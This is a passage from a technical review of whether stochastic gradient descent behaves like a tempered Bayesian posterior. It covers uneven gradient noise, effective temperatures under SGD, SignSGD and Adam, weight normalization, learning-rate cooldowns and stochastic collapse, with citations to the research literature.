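Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, extend this beyond quadratic bowls. They assume that SGD has a unique stationary distribution and define the potential Φ from its logarithm. They then prove that a population of runs steadily lowers the quantity

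average of Φ − (η/2B) × entropy

where the entropy measures how widely the population has spread. This is a free energy with η/2B as the temperature and a flat prior. Apart from a constant factor, Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points.

According to Chaudhari and Soatto, Φ does not depend on η or B. If so, cutting the learning rate would be genuine cooling, but with Φ as the energy instead of the loss. As the temperature fell, SGD would concentrate on the lowest points of Φ, which need not be the lowest points of the loss.

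Chaudhari and Soatto's second claim is that uneven noise always keeps runs circulating after their distribution has settled, so typical runs follow closed loops. The density stays constant despite this steady flow, which physicists call a probability current. An equilibrium system of the kind that a tempered posterior describes has no such currents.

*Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru, 2021) gives counterexamples. In one, the loss is quadratic and the noise covariance is the inverse of the Hessian. The noise is uneven, yet the stationary state has no current, and its potential is half the squared length of the gradient. The round cloud above is another case, because H and C share eigenvectors. In a quadratic bowl with shared eigenvectors, the weights move independently along each one and no current appears.

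The counterexamples refute the claim about currents, but their stationary distributions still do not match the posterior. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and noise inversely proportional to curvature, the potential has curvatures of 10,000 and 1, so it is not proportional to the loss. Another example casts doubt on the idea that Φ is independent of the learning rate. Its noise is equal in all directions but proportional to the loss L, and its potential is (1 + η/2B) log L, which depends on the learning rate η. The stationary density is then a power of the loss rather than an exponential. The general formula of Bradley and colleagues requires an invertible C, which a network with more weights than examples does not have. To cover that case, they add artificial noise and a penalty on large weights.

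The experimental evidence for loops is ambiguous. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each one. The changes in the weights had slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated over long intervals, but slow settling along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations. Their illustration of a run circling a saddle point uses a force with a rotating part, and such a force cannot be the gradient of any loss function.

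Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, dispute that SGD's path forms closed loops. They model SGD with momentum near the end of training and find oscillations whose frequencies depend on the curvatures. Since a real network has many unrelated curvatures, a run would almost never return to its starting point, and its path would fill a region instead of closing. They plotted each position against its velocity in a trained image classifier and saw noisy rotations. These rotations are weak evidence of uneven noise, because any system with momentum and little friction produces them, even at a single temperature.

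### How closely noise follows curvature

We can expect noisy directions to be steep ones. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for one example is the network's error on that example times the gradient of its output. Near a good fit, H is roughly the average outer product of each output gradient with itself. C averages the same products, each weighted by that example's squared error. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the output gradients, C is approximately s²H, where s² is the mean squared error.

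For losses that are negative log-likelihoods, C equals H exactly at the true weights when the model describes the data correctly, but the two matrices differ when it does not. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman fitted a logistic model to 50,000 observations generated by a slightly different rule. The measured noise of batches of 256 agreed with C/B to within about 5%, so C has to be computed from the gradients, not the curvature.

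The exact relation matters a great deal, so the table shows what four possible relations imply for a steep direction with curvature 100 and a flat one with curvature 1.

| Noise covariance | Temperature, steep ÷ flat | Variance of weights, steep ÷ flat |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 1 | 1/100 |
| Proportional to H | 100 | 1 |
| Proportional to H² | 10,000 | 100 |
| Proportional to the inverse of H | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

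Kunin and colleagues tested the second row indirectly. If C is proportional to H, the potential that governs the weights, which they call the modified loss, has the same curvature in every direction that H affects. They continued training a ResNet-18 image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and projected the path of its weights onto the steepest and thirtieth steepest directions, whose curvatures differ about sixfold. The path was about equally wide along both. At a single temperature it would have been about 2.4 times as wide along the flatter direction, and with noise proportional to H² it would have been 2.4 times as wide along the steeper one.

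The similar spread in the two directions fits noise proportional to curvature, but the comparison was made by eye on a single run. If the run had not yet settled along the flatter direction, its spread there would look too small, which could hide a difference in width. The proportionality was also assumed rather than measured.

Other work gives less precise support. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, cite earlier measurements in which noise and curvature align strongly. In their own model, each batch has a loss surface shifted by a small random amount, which makes C proportional to H². Alignment alone therefore does not show which row of the table applies.

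The evidence that noise is uneven is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula. Chaudhari and Soatto computed the gradient covariance of small networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR images. Its rank, the number of directions with noise above a numerical threshold, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. Among those directions, the noise still varied over a very wide range.

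A direction with neither noise nor curvature is a particular problem for the cooling view. The posterior spreads along it as far as the prior allows, which lowers λ and makes the posterior favour simple phases. SGD does not spread along it at all, because nothing moves the weights in that direction.

### What uneven noise does to a transition

SGD can still favour wide regions when its noise is uneven, through the entropic force that Liu and colleagues describe. Let the temperature be T_wall across the river valley and T_river along it, both constant. With f for the height of the floor and a for the curvature of the walls, as before, the effective loss along the river is f + ½T_wall log a. The random motion along the river has temperature T_river, so the stationary density along it is proportional to

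exp(−(f + ½T_wall log a)/T_river)

T_wall sets the tradeoff between a low floor and wide walls, and T_river sets how strongly runs concentrate where that tradeoff is best. In a posterior the two temperatures are equal. Suppose the floor is level and two equally long stretches of the valley have wall curvatures 1 and 4. At a single temperature, the wider stretch holds twice as much probability as the narrower one. If T_wall is ten times T_river, the wider stretch holds about a thousand times as much. Yang and colleagues derive this preference for flat solutions from the same kind of valley.

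They also simulated a valley in which the lowest point and the widest point differ. The loss was lowest at y = 0, where the walls had curvature 8, and the valley was widest at y = ±1. With little noise, the runs settled at the lowest point. Above a critical noise level, they settled at a wider point, which moved further out as the noise increased. A run that crossed this level during learning-rate decay would change its solution continuously, as in a second-order transition. Numerical solutions showed steady currents circling the preferred point, so the transition occurred out of equilibrium.

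The transition depends on the temperature across the valley, not on the average over both directions. For these parameters, the critical level corresponds to a temperature of 0.032 across the valley at y = 0, and a posterior of the same valley would also change its preferred point at that temperature. But the noise along the river was close to zero, so the average temperature of the two directions was only 0.016. Using this average in the posterior formula would put the transition at twice the actual learning rate. In a network where only 1% of directions carry noise, the same mistake could put it off by a factor of about a hundred.

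Between separate basins, uneven noise can remove the swap altogether. Consider a single weight and two basins, each with its own curvature h, noise variance C and temperature T = ηC/(2B). Let b be the height of the barrier above the floor of a basin. If the noise changes only at the top of the barrier, the formula of Bradley and colleagues gives each basin a probability proportional to

exp(b/T)/√(Ch)

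Suppose the wide basin has curvature 1 and a floor at 0.001, the narrow one has curvature 4 and a floor at zero, and the barrier between them reaches 0.011. If the noise is equal in both, the narrow basin holds more probability below T = 0.0014, as it would in a posterior. If the noise is instead proportional to curvature, the narrow basin is four times as hot as the wide one. The wide basin then holds more probability at every learning rate, and its share grows as the learning rate falls. When the wide basin's temperature is 0.0014, it holds about 600 times as much probability as the narrow one.

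The height of the barrier between basins also affects where runs end up, though it doesn't affect which basin a posterior favours. Runs leave a hot basin more easily than a cold one, and a higher barrier magnifies the difference. Huang and Deng describe the same effect in their review, where noise that follows curvature destabilizes sharp minima more than flat ones.

The shift can also go the other way. If C is about s²H, a phase that fits the data better has smaller errors and therefore less noise for the same curvature. A deep phase can then be the colder one, and runs can stay in it even at learning rates where the posterior favours the shallower phase. The earlier calculation of a critical learning rate of 0.067 for the pentagon and hexagon used c = 1 in both phases. If their noise differs, the swap could happen at a higher or lower rate, or not at all.

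### Whether one temperature can be good enough

A defender of the cooling view can accept that the noise is uneven but argue that one temperature is still a good approximation late in training, or within the few directions that matter. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, for example, replace the noise matrix with a single number for each region.

Physicists can test for a single temperature without assuming a Gibbs distribution. They use the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which holds that in equilibrium, temperature sets the ratio between a system's spontaneous fluctuations and its response to a small push. They measure both over a range of time delays and plot the response against the correlation between earlier and later positions. A straight line means that one temperature relates them at every delay, and the slope gives this effective temperature.

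Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applied this test to a single-layer network that separates two clouds of points. They described its training with equations that become exact as the numbers of weights and examples both grow very large. When the network could not fit all the examples, plain SGD reached a stationary state and the plot was essentially straight. A higher learning rate gave a higher effective temperature. When the network could fit every example, the effective temperature approached zero as training went on.

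The straight line is the best evidence that a single temperature can describe SGD, but the model makes this outcome likely because each cloud has the same spread in every direction. Apart from the line joining the clouds' centres, no direction is much noisier than another. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the same plot would bend. At short delays its slope would give the average temperature, 0.0025. After about 100 steps, the position in the steep direction would no longer be correlated with its starting value, and the slope would give the temperature of the flat direction, 0.00005. The same measurement in a deep network would directly test the reply.

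The effective temperature also did not follow η/B. It was highest at an intermediate batch size and fell towards zero for both very small and full batches. At least part of this pattern arises because Mignacco and Urbani add up the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, so a smaller batch also means a shorter step.

In the networks Chaudhari and Soatto tested, the noise was as uneven at the end of training as near the beginning. They compared the spectrum of the gradient covariance after 20%, 40% and 100% of training and found the three almost indistinguishable. Cutting the learning rate does not make the noise more even either, because it lowers the temperature in every direction by the same factor.

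A single temperature fits somewhat better if we consider only a few steep directions. If the path that Kunin and colleagues observed reflects a settled distribution, the temperatures of the steepest and thirtieth-steepest directions differ about sixfold, far less than the hundredfold gap in the example. A sixfold difference is still too large to locate a transition like the one between pentagon and hexagon, where the posterior goes from 10% to 90% hexagon while nβ rises by half.

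One number does work well for quantities that depend only on the total noise. Kunin and colleagues derived the average squared length of a weight update at the end of training:

η² tr C/(B(1 − m²))

where m is the momentum coefficient. They estimated tr C from a single setting of a trained ResNet-18 and then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum one at a time. The formula predicted the measured lengths almost exactly, and they took this as a strong sign that the network stayed in the same quadratic basin throughout. Since the formula contains only the trace, its success is compatible with any division of the noise among directions.

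## Whether learning rate over batch size works for Adam, normalized networks and vanishing noise

The SGD temperature ηc/(2B) applies when each step is η times a batch gradient and the per-example noise variance c stays constant. Most modern training departs from this. Adam rescales the gradient before each step. Normalization layers make the effect of a step depend on the length of the weight vector. And if a network can fit every training example exactly, its gradient noise shrinks toward zero during training.

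### Adam and the square root of the batch size

SignSGD is the simplest method that ignores the size of the gradient. It moves every weight by exactly η, against the sign of its gradient. Researchers often study it in place of Adam, whose steps also have a roughly constant length.

Consider a weight at distance x from the minimum of a bowl with curvature a. Its true gradient is ax, and the noise in the batch gradient has standard deviation σ = √(c/B). Near the minimum the noise is much larger than ax, so the sign is almost a coin toss, with an average of only √(2/π) · ax/σ. Each step adds η² to the variance of x, while the slight bias in the sign removes a fraction 2√(2/π) · ηa/σ of it. The two effects balance when the variance is √(π/8) · ησ/a. A Gibbs distribution in the same bowl has variance T/a, so

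T = √(π/8) · ησ ≈ 0.63 η√(c/B)

Half of this is the thermal loss per direction that Liu and colleagues used to interpret their GPT-2 runs.

The temperature depends on √B rather than B because a larger batch does not shorten the steps and only makes their signs correct more often. Cutting η tenfold lowers the temperature tenfold, as in SGD, but raising B tenfold lowers it only about 3.2 times. Matching the tenfold cut in η would take a batch a hundred times as large. The GPT-2 runs varied only η, so their straight line is consistent with both η/√B and η/B.

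The temperature also varies less between directions under Adam than under SGD. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives the stationary spread of the weights for several optimizers. The variance in each direction is proportional to the noise variance divided by the curvature under SGD, and to the noise's standard deviation divided by the curvature under SignSGD and Adam. If a steep direction has a hundred times the noise variance of a flat one, its temperature is a hundred times as high under SGD but only ten times as high under Adam. This assumes that the directions of curvature line up with individual weights, because Adam rescales each weight separately.

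Weight decay complicates the picture for AdamW. With a weight-decay coefficient θ, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find a stationary variance of

ησ / (2(a + θσ))

This is exactly the variance of a posterior with temperature ησ/2 and a normal prior of variance η/(2θ). Cutting η tenfold lowers the temperature tenfold and narrows the prior, as in the cold-posterior studies that raise both the prior and the likelihood to the power β. A larger batch lowers the temperature but leaves the prior unchanged, so even a correctly chosen batch increase is not quite equivalent to a rate cut.

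*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the square-root rule from a single bowl to whole loss curves. It analysed regression with infinitely many features, where the curvatures fall off as a power law and the noise is proportional to curvature. The loss splits into error from the part of the target not yet learned and error from the noise of past steps that has not yet decayed. For SignSGD, training time advances by η√B per step, and noise enters at rate η/√B per unit of that time. For SGD, the corresponding quantities are η and η/B.

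SignSGD learns faster than SGD on this clock, but the effect of past noise fades more slowly. If the curvature of feature j is proportional to j⁻⁴, the loss from an old burst of noise decays as t^(−1.5) under SignSGD and as t^(−1.75) under SGD. Noise from before a learning-rate cut should therefore last longer with a sign-based method.

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on language models with about 100 million parameters, using both SignSGD and Adam. They fitted it to the loss under a cosine schedule and under a schedule with two abrupt cuts, and it accurately predicted the loss under a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In another test, at constant η, a fit to batches of 64 and 128 sequences predicted the loss curve for batches of 256.

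The results apply less directly to Adam than to SignSGD. Wang and colleagues extend the theory to Adam with a heuristic argument that assumes noise dominates the gradients, Adam's running averages reflect the current noise level, and past gradients fade from the momentum in much less time than the weights take to settle. They leave a rigorous treatment for future work. The batch-size predictions covered only a fourfold range at constant η, so they do not test whether a larger batch can replace a cooldown.

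The AdamW experiment by Zhou and colleagues contradicts the square-root rule. A sixteenfold larger batch matched a sixteenfold cut in η, but under the rule it should have matched a fourfold cut.

Part of the explanation may be that Adam's running averages take time to adjust. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes how, just after a batch increase, Adam still divides by the size of the older, noisier gradients. During that lag, Adam behaves like SGD with a fixed rescaling, and the temperature falls in proportion to 1/B. But the lag lasts only about 20 steps at the setting Wang and colleagues used, so it probably cannot explain a match over a long run. The rule could also fail wherever the true gradient is larger than the noise, because a larger batch then hardly changes the number Adam divides by.

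The Olmo-core report treats square-root scaling as a local approximation. It cites measurements in which the best learning rate for Adam grew as a power of B, with an exponent between ½ and 1, before levelling off. How η should scale with B is therefore unsettled for Adam. This matters little for a schedule that changes only η, because the temperature is proportional to η under either rule as long as the noise stays constant.

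### Normalized networks warm up again after a cut

A normalization layer rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, so doubling the weights that feed into it leaves the output unchanged. If this holds for all the weights, the loss is scale-invariant, meaning it depends on the direction of the weight vector w but not on its length ‖w‖.

In such a network, doubling ‖w‖ halves the gradient, because w has to move twice as far to change direction by the same amount. A step of a given length also turns the longer vector through half the angle. The effective learning rate for the direction of w is therefore η/‖w‖².

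The length itself depends on two opposing effects. The gradient is always at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras's theorem every step lengthens the vector. If V is the average squared length of the batch gradient at ‖w‖ = 1, a step adds η²V/‖w‖² to ‖w‖². Weight decay removes about 2ηθ‖w‖². The two cancel when ‖w‖⁴ = ηV/(2θ), which makes the effective learning rate

η/‖w‖² = √(2ηθ/V)

With V constant, a tenfold cut in η eventually lowers the effective rate by √10, or about 3.2 times. The length cannot adjust at once, however, so the effective rate first falls the full tenfold. Lengthening is now weaker relative to weight decay, so the weights shrink and the effective rate climbs back. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, derive the equation for this recovery. If the run had settled before the cut, its solution t steps later,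 as a fraction of the old effective rate, is

1/√(10 + 90 exp(−4ηθt))

where η is the new learning rate. Suppose η falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and θ = 0.0005. The effective rate drops to 10% of its old value, reaches 15% after 50,000 steps and 26% after 150,000, and ends at 32%. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, 50,000 steps are about 128 epochs.

Li, Lyu and Arora use this to explain why the error of image classifiers often falls sharply after a learning-rate cut and then slowly rises. It also explains why engineers usually stop training soon after the final cut, before the noise returns.

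Their experiments support the prediction that only the product ηθ matters in the long run. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with three schedules. One kept η and θ constant, another started with four times the learning rate and halved it twice, and the last did the same with the weight decay. From epoch 81 all three had the same ηθ, and their errors, averaged over 500 runs each, were almost identical. They also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with five random schedules. Once the settings became equal, all five schedules led to the same accuracy, weight length and effective rate.

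One test separates the learning rate from the temperature especially well. It cut the learning rate η tenfold and raised θ tenfold at the same time, keeping the product ηθ constant. The effective rate fell to a tenth, then recovered completely in a number of steps almost proportional to 1/(ηθ). A learning-rate cut can therefore produce only temporary cooling.

In these experiments, the network's behaviour settles even though the distribution of its weights doesn't. Li, Lyu and Arora found that the distance between saved copies of the weights kept growing with the time between them, whereas it would level off if the distribution had settled. So even if different runs agree in their predictions, that doesn't show that SGD has reached a tempered posterior over weights.

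Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, work out the temperature when the noise is equally strong in every direction along the sphere of possible weight directions. If s² is the variance of the batch gradient per direction at ‖w‖ = 1, and d is the number of weights, then

T = √(ηθs²/(2(d − 1)))

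Under this assumption, the directions of the weights follow a Gibbs distribution with the loss as the energy. In ordinary training, cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the temperature at which the system settles by a factor of √10. If the length of the weights is held fixed, the temperature falls by a factor of ten and stays there.

The formula also still allows a larger batch to substitute for a smaller learning rate. Since s² is proportional to 1/B, the settled temperature is proportional to √(ηθ/B), so making the batch ten times larger has the same eventual effect as making η ten times smaller. Li, Lyu and Arora make the same point for networks without batch normalization.

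Sadrtdinov and colleagues compare a settled run to an ideal gas, with weight decay as the pressure and half the squared length of the weights as the volume. The weights shrink with stronger weight decay and grow with higher temperature. To test this, they trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and θ. The weight lengths closely followed the formula except at large η and θ. The analogy also predicts how the change in the weights' entropy, or spread, with η relates to its change with θ, and this relation held to within about 3%.

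The entropy test is weaker evidence for a temperature than it seems, because the relation holds whenever the length follows ‖w‖⁴ ∝ η/θ and the distribution of directions, whatever its shape, depends only on ηθ. For real networks, whose noise is uneven, Sadrtdinov and colleagues replace the loss with an unknown potential, following Chaudhari and Soatto. The measured s² also changed with the settings. At θ = 0.1, the calculated temperature fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, so cutting η within that range would eventually raise the temperature.

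The analysis does not cover Adam, but a similar balance suggests how AdamW would behave. If each of d weights moves by about η per step, the updates add η²d to ‖w‖² and weight decay removes 2ηθ‖w‖², so ‖w‖² settles at ηd/(2θ). The step size relative to ‖w‖ is then √(2ηθ), which again falls only by a factor of 3.2 after a tenfold cut in η. Reaching this new equilibrium takes on the order of 1/(2ηθ) steps. At θ = 0.1 and a new rate of 0.00005, that is 100,000 steps, far longer than most cooldowns. A typical language-model run would therefore end with the relative step size of its normalized weights still reduced by nearly the full factor of ten.

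### Noise that disappears at a perfect fit

If a network can fit every example perfectly, the gradient of each example is zero at the best solution. The gradient there no longer varies between batches, so the noise variance c falls to zero as the run approaches that solution. Under the formula nβ = 2B/(ηc), β then goes to infinity even if the learning rate stays constant.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, looked for this effect by measuring the temperature instead of calculating it from η. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at many constant learning rates, keeping the weight vector at a fixed length so that the effective learning rate could not drift. At each rate, they recorded the average training loss and estimated the entropy of the weights. In physics, temperature is the rate at which energy rises with entropy, so they took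 the slope of loss against entropy as the temperature.

A small network with 8 channels, which could not fit all the images, behaved as the cooling view predicts. Its loss and entropy settled at nearly every learning rate, and the temperature rose steadily with η. A network with 64 channels, which could fit them all, did the same at rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling throughout 1.6 million steps, and the temperature estimated during training decayed towards zero. Mignacco and Urbani had found the same contrast in their solvable model.

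The small network's results are consistent with a tempered posterior but do not establish one. The method chooses a temperature for each learning rate so that the observed distribution has lower free energy than the distributions at the other learning rates. This test fails if no such temperature exists or if the temperature does not rise with η, but many non-Gibbs families of distributions would pass it. The entropy estimate is also rough, since it uses 1,000 successive weight vectors in a space with far more dimensions.

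Even the large network may not have reached a perfect fit. As it trained on 50,000 images, the typical length of a batch gradient shrank only as the 0.78 power of the length of the full gradient. If the noise vanished at the solution, the two lengths should eventually shrink in proportion, which means an exponent of 1. The exponent moved towards 1 when Sadrtdinov and colleagues used fewer images. The temperature at very low learning rates could therefore still be slightly above zero, with the runs too short to reveal it.

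Vanishing noise changes whether a cooldown is useful at all. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, consider a bowl of curvature a in which the standard deviation of the noise is a fixed multiple r of the gradient. Each SGD step multiplies the average of x² by

(1 − ηa)² + η²r²a²

There is no constant term, so the loss falls to zero at a constant learning rate as long as this factor is below 1. With a = 1 and r = 0.5, the factor is 0.2 at η = 0.8 and about 0.85 at η = 0.08, so cutting the rate from 0.8 to 0.08 only makes the loss fall more slowly.

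SignSGD behaves very differently on the same loss with the same noise, because each step has length η however close the minimum is. Two successive positions therefore cannot both be closer than η/2 to the minimum. The gradient and its noise shrink together, so the sign of the noisy gradient is equally reliable at every distance. With r = 0.5 and normal noise, it is correct 97.7% of the time. The weight keeps hopping around the minimum, and the loss cannot settle below a floor proportional to η².

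| Noise near the minimum | SGD at constant η | SignSGD at constant η |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Excess loss proportional to η | Excess loss proportional to η |
| Proportional to the gradient | No lasting excess loss | Excess loss proportional to η² |

The η² in the table agrees with the earlier rule that SignSGD's thermal loss is proportional to ησ, because σ is now proportional to η at the distance where the weight hops. A tenfold cut in η would therefore lower the thermal loss a hundredfold. But a temperature describes this state poorly, because the steps are as long as the cloud is wide. At r = 0.5, the continuous approximation behind a Gibbs distribution underestimates the variance by a factor of 88.

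In simulations with 20 directions of different curvature, Singh and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate separately for each cooldown length. When the noise was proportional to the gradient, a cooldown over 95% of the run raised SGD's final loss from 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ but lowered SignSGD's by a factor of more than a million. Once they added a small amount of constant noise, every method benefited from a cooldown.

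They also trained a two-layer network on 1,500 images of handwritten digits. The gradient noise fell by more than two orders of magnitude during training, though more slowly than exact proportionality would require. SGD did best without a cooldown, and its final loss was 2.4 times as high when the cooldown took up 95% of the run. A long cooldown lowered SignSGD's final loss from 0.077 to 0.066, still far above SGD's.

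Adam also did best with no cooldown in this experiment, so SignSGD approximated it poorly. Adam's steps shrank from 33% to 2% of a full sign step's length because the gradients fell faster than its running average, which still included earlier, larger gradients. On the simulated bowl, where this did not happen, AdamW had the same η² floor as SignSGD.

Large language models are probably closer to the case of constant noise, because their training sets are usually too large to memorize and nobody can predict every next word with certainty. Lowering η should then remove excess loss under both SGD and Adam. But Singh and colleagues point out that their models cannot explain why cooldowns of about 20–35% of a run work well in practice. In the models, the best choice is either no cooldown or one lasting nearly the whole run. The models have no river along which a high learning rate keeps making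 progress, so they leave out the progress that a very long cooldown would sacrifice.

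## Whether a lower learning rate ever changes the solution

In language models, most of the drop in loss during a cooldown seems to come from the weights fluctuating less around one solution. But a lower learning rate can also change the solution. Image classifiers trained on specially built data learned some patterns only after the rate fell, and in some solvable models a high rate makes weak patterns impossible to learn.

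### Patterns that networks learn after the cut

In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that separates simple patterns from complex ones. Each of its ten categories is identified by 10 simple patterns in half the data and by 100 complex patterns in the other half. An image classifier trained with two learning-rate cuts learned the simple patterns quickly at the high rate, and most of the accuracy it gained when the rate fell came from the complex patterns.

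Networks trained at lower constant learning rates learned more complex patterns, and the lowest rate ended with about the same accuracy as the decaying schedule. Starting at a high rate helped only when You et al. added 10% noisy data. A network trained at a low rate throughout then memorized the noise and did worse on the complex patterns.

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network and two kinds of pattern. In the first kind, a straight boundary separates the classes, but the examples vary so much that the network needs many of them to find it. The second kind has only three closely spaced directions, with the middle one in the opposite class, so no straight boundary can separate them. A network can easily memorize them, however.

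Suppose 20% of the examples contain only the pattern with a straight boundary, 20% only the pattern with three directions, and 60% both. At a high rate, the network first learns the boundary from the 80% of examples that contain it, and memorizes the three directions only after the rate falls. A network that starts at a low rate memorizes the three directions first. The examples with both patterns then contribute little to further training, so the network has to learn the boundary from the 20% that contain only that pattern.

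Li, Wei and Ma tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a small, easily memorized patch to some images. About 20% of the examples were images without a patch, 16% contained only a patch, and 64% had both. The network with a high initial rate ignored the patch until the rate fell at epoch 30, while the low-rate network learned it very quickly. The low-rate network then reached only 70% accuracy on unmodified images, compared with about 83% for a low-rate network trained on the full original dataset.

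In a third run, they kept the rate low but added random noise to the signals inside the network, then reduced it at epoch 30. This network also memorized the patch only after the noise fell, so the timing depended on the noise rather than the step size.

In the proof by Li, Wei and Ma, the network has not learned the pattern at the high learning rate, because learning it requires particular neurons to respond and the noise keeps changing which ones do. In the image experiments, the network may already have learned the pattern, with noise in the weights blurring it. To check, one could average the weights over many steps at the high rate and then test for the pattern. Averaging would make the pattern clearer only if the network had already learned it.

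Neither result is a posterior transition. Two networks that finish at the same low rate can have learned different things because they started at different rates, whereas a posterior at a given temperature does not depend on earlier temperatures. Uneven noise cannot explain this difference, since the proof uses noise that is equally strong in all directions. The networks in the proof stop training once their loss is low enough, whether or not they have reached a stationary distribution.

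You et al. also argue that decay does not simply let a network settle into a minimum. They reason that if it did, a run at a high rate would occasionally reach the post-decay accuracy by chance, and their CIFAR-10 runs never did. But a large network should not reach it by chance even if decay only lets the network settle. With a million directions at one temperature, the total thermal loss varies by only about 0.14% of its average, so the run practically never comes near the bottom of the minimum.

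### Evidence from ordinary data

*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) notes that evidence about complex patterns usually comes from specific artificial settings. Researchers can't label each pattern in ordinary data as simple or complex, so the evidence there is less direct.

You et al. tested how well ImageNet features transfer to other tasks. Their ResNet-50 reached 54.0% accuracy on ImageNet before the first learning-rate cut, 69.3% before the second and 75.9% at the end. They reasoned that complex patterns should be more specific to ImageNet and so should help less on other tasks. With further training on 250 categories of sketches, the accuracy gain after the first cut was 14% of the gain on ImageNet, and the gain after the second was 11%. On bird species, the gains were 25% and 24% of those on ImageNet. These declines are small, and longer training might make features more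 specialized even without a cut.

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes a similar order of learning. At a high learning rate, the loss stops falling, but the network keeps learning a representation that uses fewer features. The network fits the data closely only when the rate falls. In one experiment, test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule.

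Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high learning rates make networks less dependent on misleading cues and easier to compress. The patch in the CIFAR-10 experiment is a cue of this kind. The finding held across several datasets, models and optimizers, so the earlier results are less likely to have depended on one artificial dataset. But it doesn't show what a network learns when the rate falls.

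The evidence from language models is suggestive but ambiguous. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three cooldowns from different points in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. Test scores rose quickly after each cooldown began. In a later cooldown, after about 10 trillion tokens, the gains were especially large on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

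Less noise could produce such gains, even though they may look like new abilities. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves 35% of the problems. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it solves 60%.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows that a cooldown can also reveal an advantage that a model gained earlier. It compared 135-million-parameter models trained with and without weight decay. The model with weight decay finished behind when the cooldown took up 10% of training, but overtook the other during a cooldown that took up 30%. The paper attributes this to weight decay keeping the effective learning rate higher early on, so that the model learned more but also carried more noise. The longer cooldown removed enough of that noise for the difference to show.

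A schedule can also determine which solution a run reaches, even if the run learns nothing new during the decay. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, SGD with a decaying rate can reach a good basin in polynomial time where a small fixed rate would take exponential time. The run explores while the rate is high, then settles as it falls.

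### How noise can hold a weight at zero

If a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, and it outputs zero for zero input, then the gradient for these weights is zero on every example and SGD never moves them. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they remain copies. A network with dead or duplicate neurons is in effect a smaller network.

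Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, showed that gradient noise can pull a network into such a state even when the loss slopes away from it. A single weight w is enough to see how. Near w = 0, let the loss be a constant minus ½aw², so that it falls on both sides, and let the per-example noise variance be κw², which vanishes at zero. Each SGD step multiplies w by

1 + ηa + η√(κ/B) ξ

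where ξ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The average multiplier is above 1, but a typical run follows the average logarithm of the multiplier, which for small steps is about ηa − η²κ/(2B). The weight therefore shrinks to zero if

η > 2Ba/κ

and moves away from zero if η is below this threshold.

For example, let a = 0.5 and κ/B = 25, which puts the threshold at η = 0.04, and let ξ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. At η = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.55 or 0.55. One step of each multiplies w by 0.85, so w typically shrinks by about 8% per step, even though the average multiplier is 1.05. At η = 0.01 the multiplier is 1.055 or 0.955, and w typically grows by about 0.4% per step. Cutting the rate therefore makes a typical run leave w = 0 instead of converging to it.

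*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) had already found one-weight problems that show this behaviour. In the lecture *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)* (2023), Ganguli compares the trap to a mountain with a very cold top and hot surroundings. A particle that reaches the top stays there because nothing shakes it loose. The temperature in this picture depends on position, so no single β describes it.

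The loss ¼(w² − a)² has the same downward curvature at zero and two minima at plus and minus √a. Writing q for ηκ/B, the stationary density below the threshold is proportional to

|w|^(2a/q − 2) exp(−w²/q)

(Chen, Kunin and colleagues print a different power of w, which does not fit their own threshold.) Under this density, the average of w² is a − q/2, and the average loss is (aq − q²/4)/4. With a = 1, the loss is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.1875 at half the threshold rate and 0.0475 at a tenth of it. At and above the threshold, w is zero and the loss stays at 0.25, so the stationary loss does not jump. A sudden cut in the learning rate could still produce a large drop in loss if it takes the rate well below the threshold.

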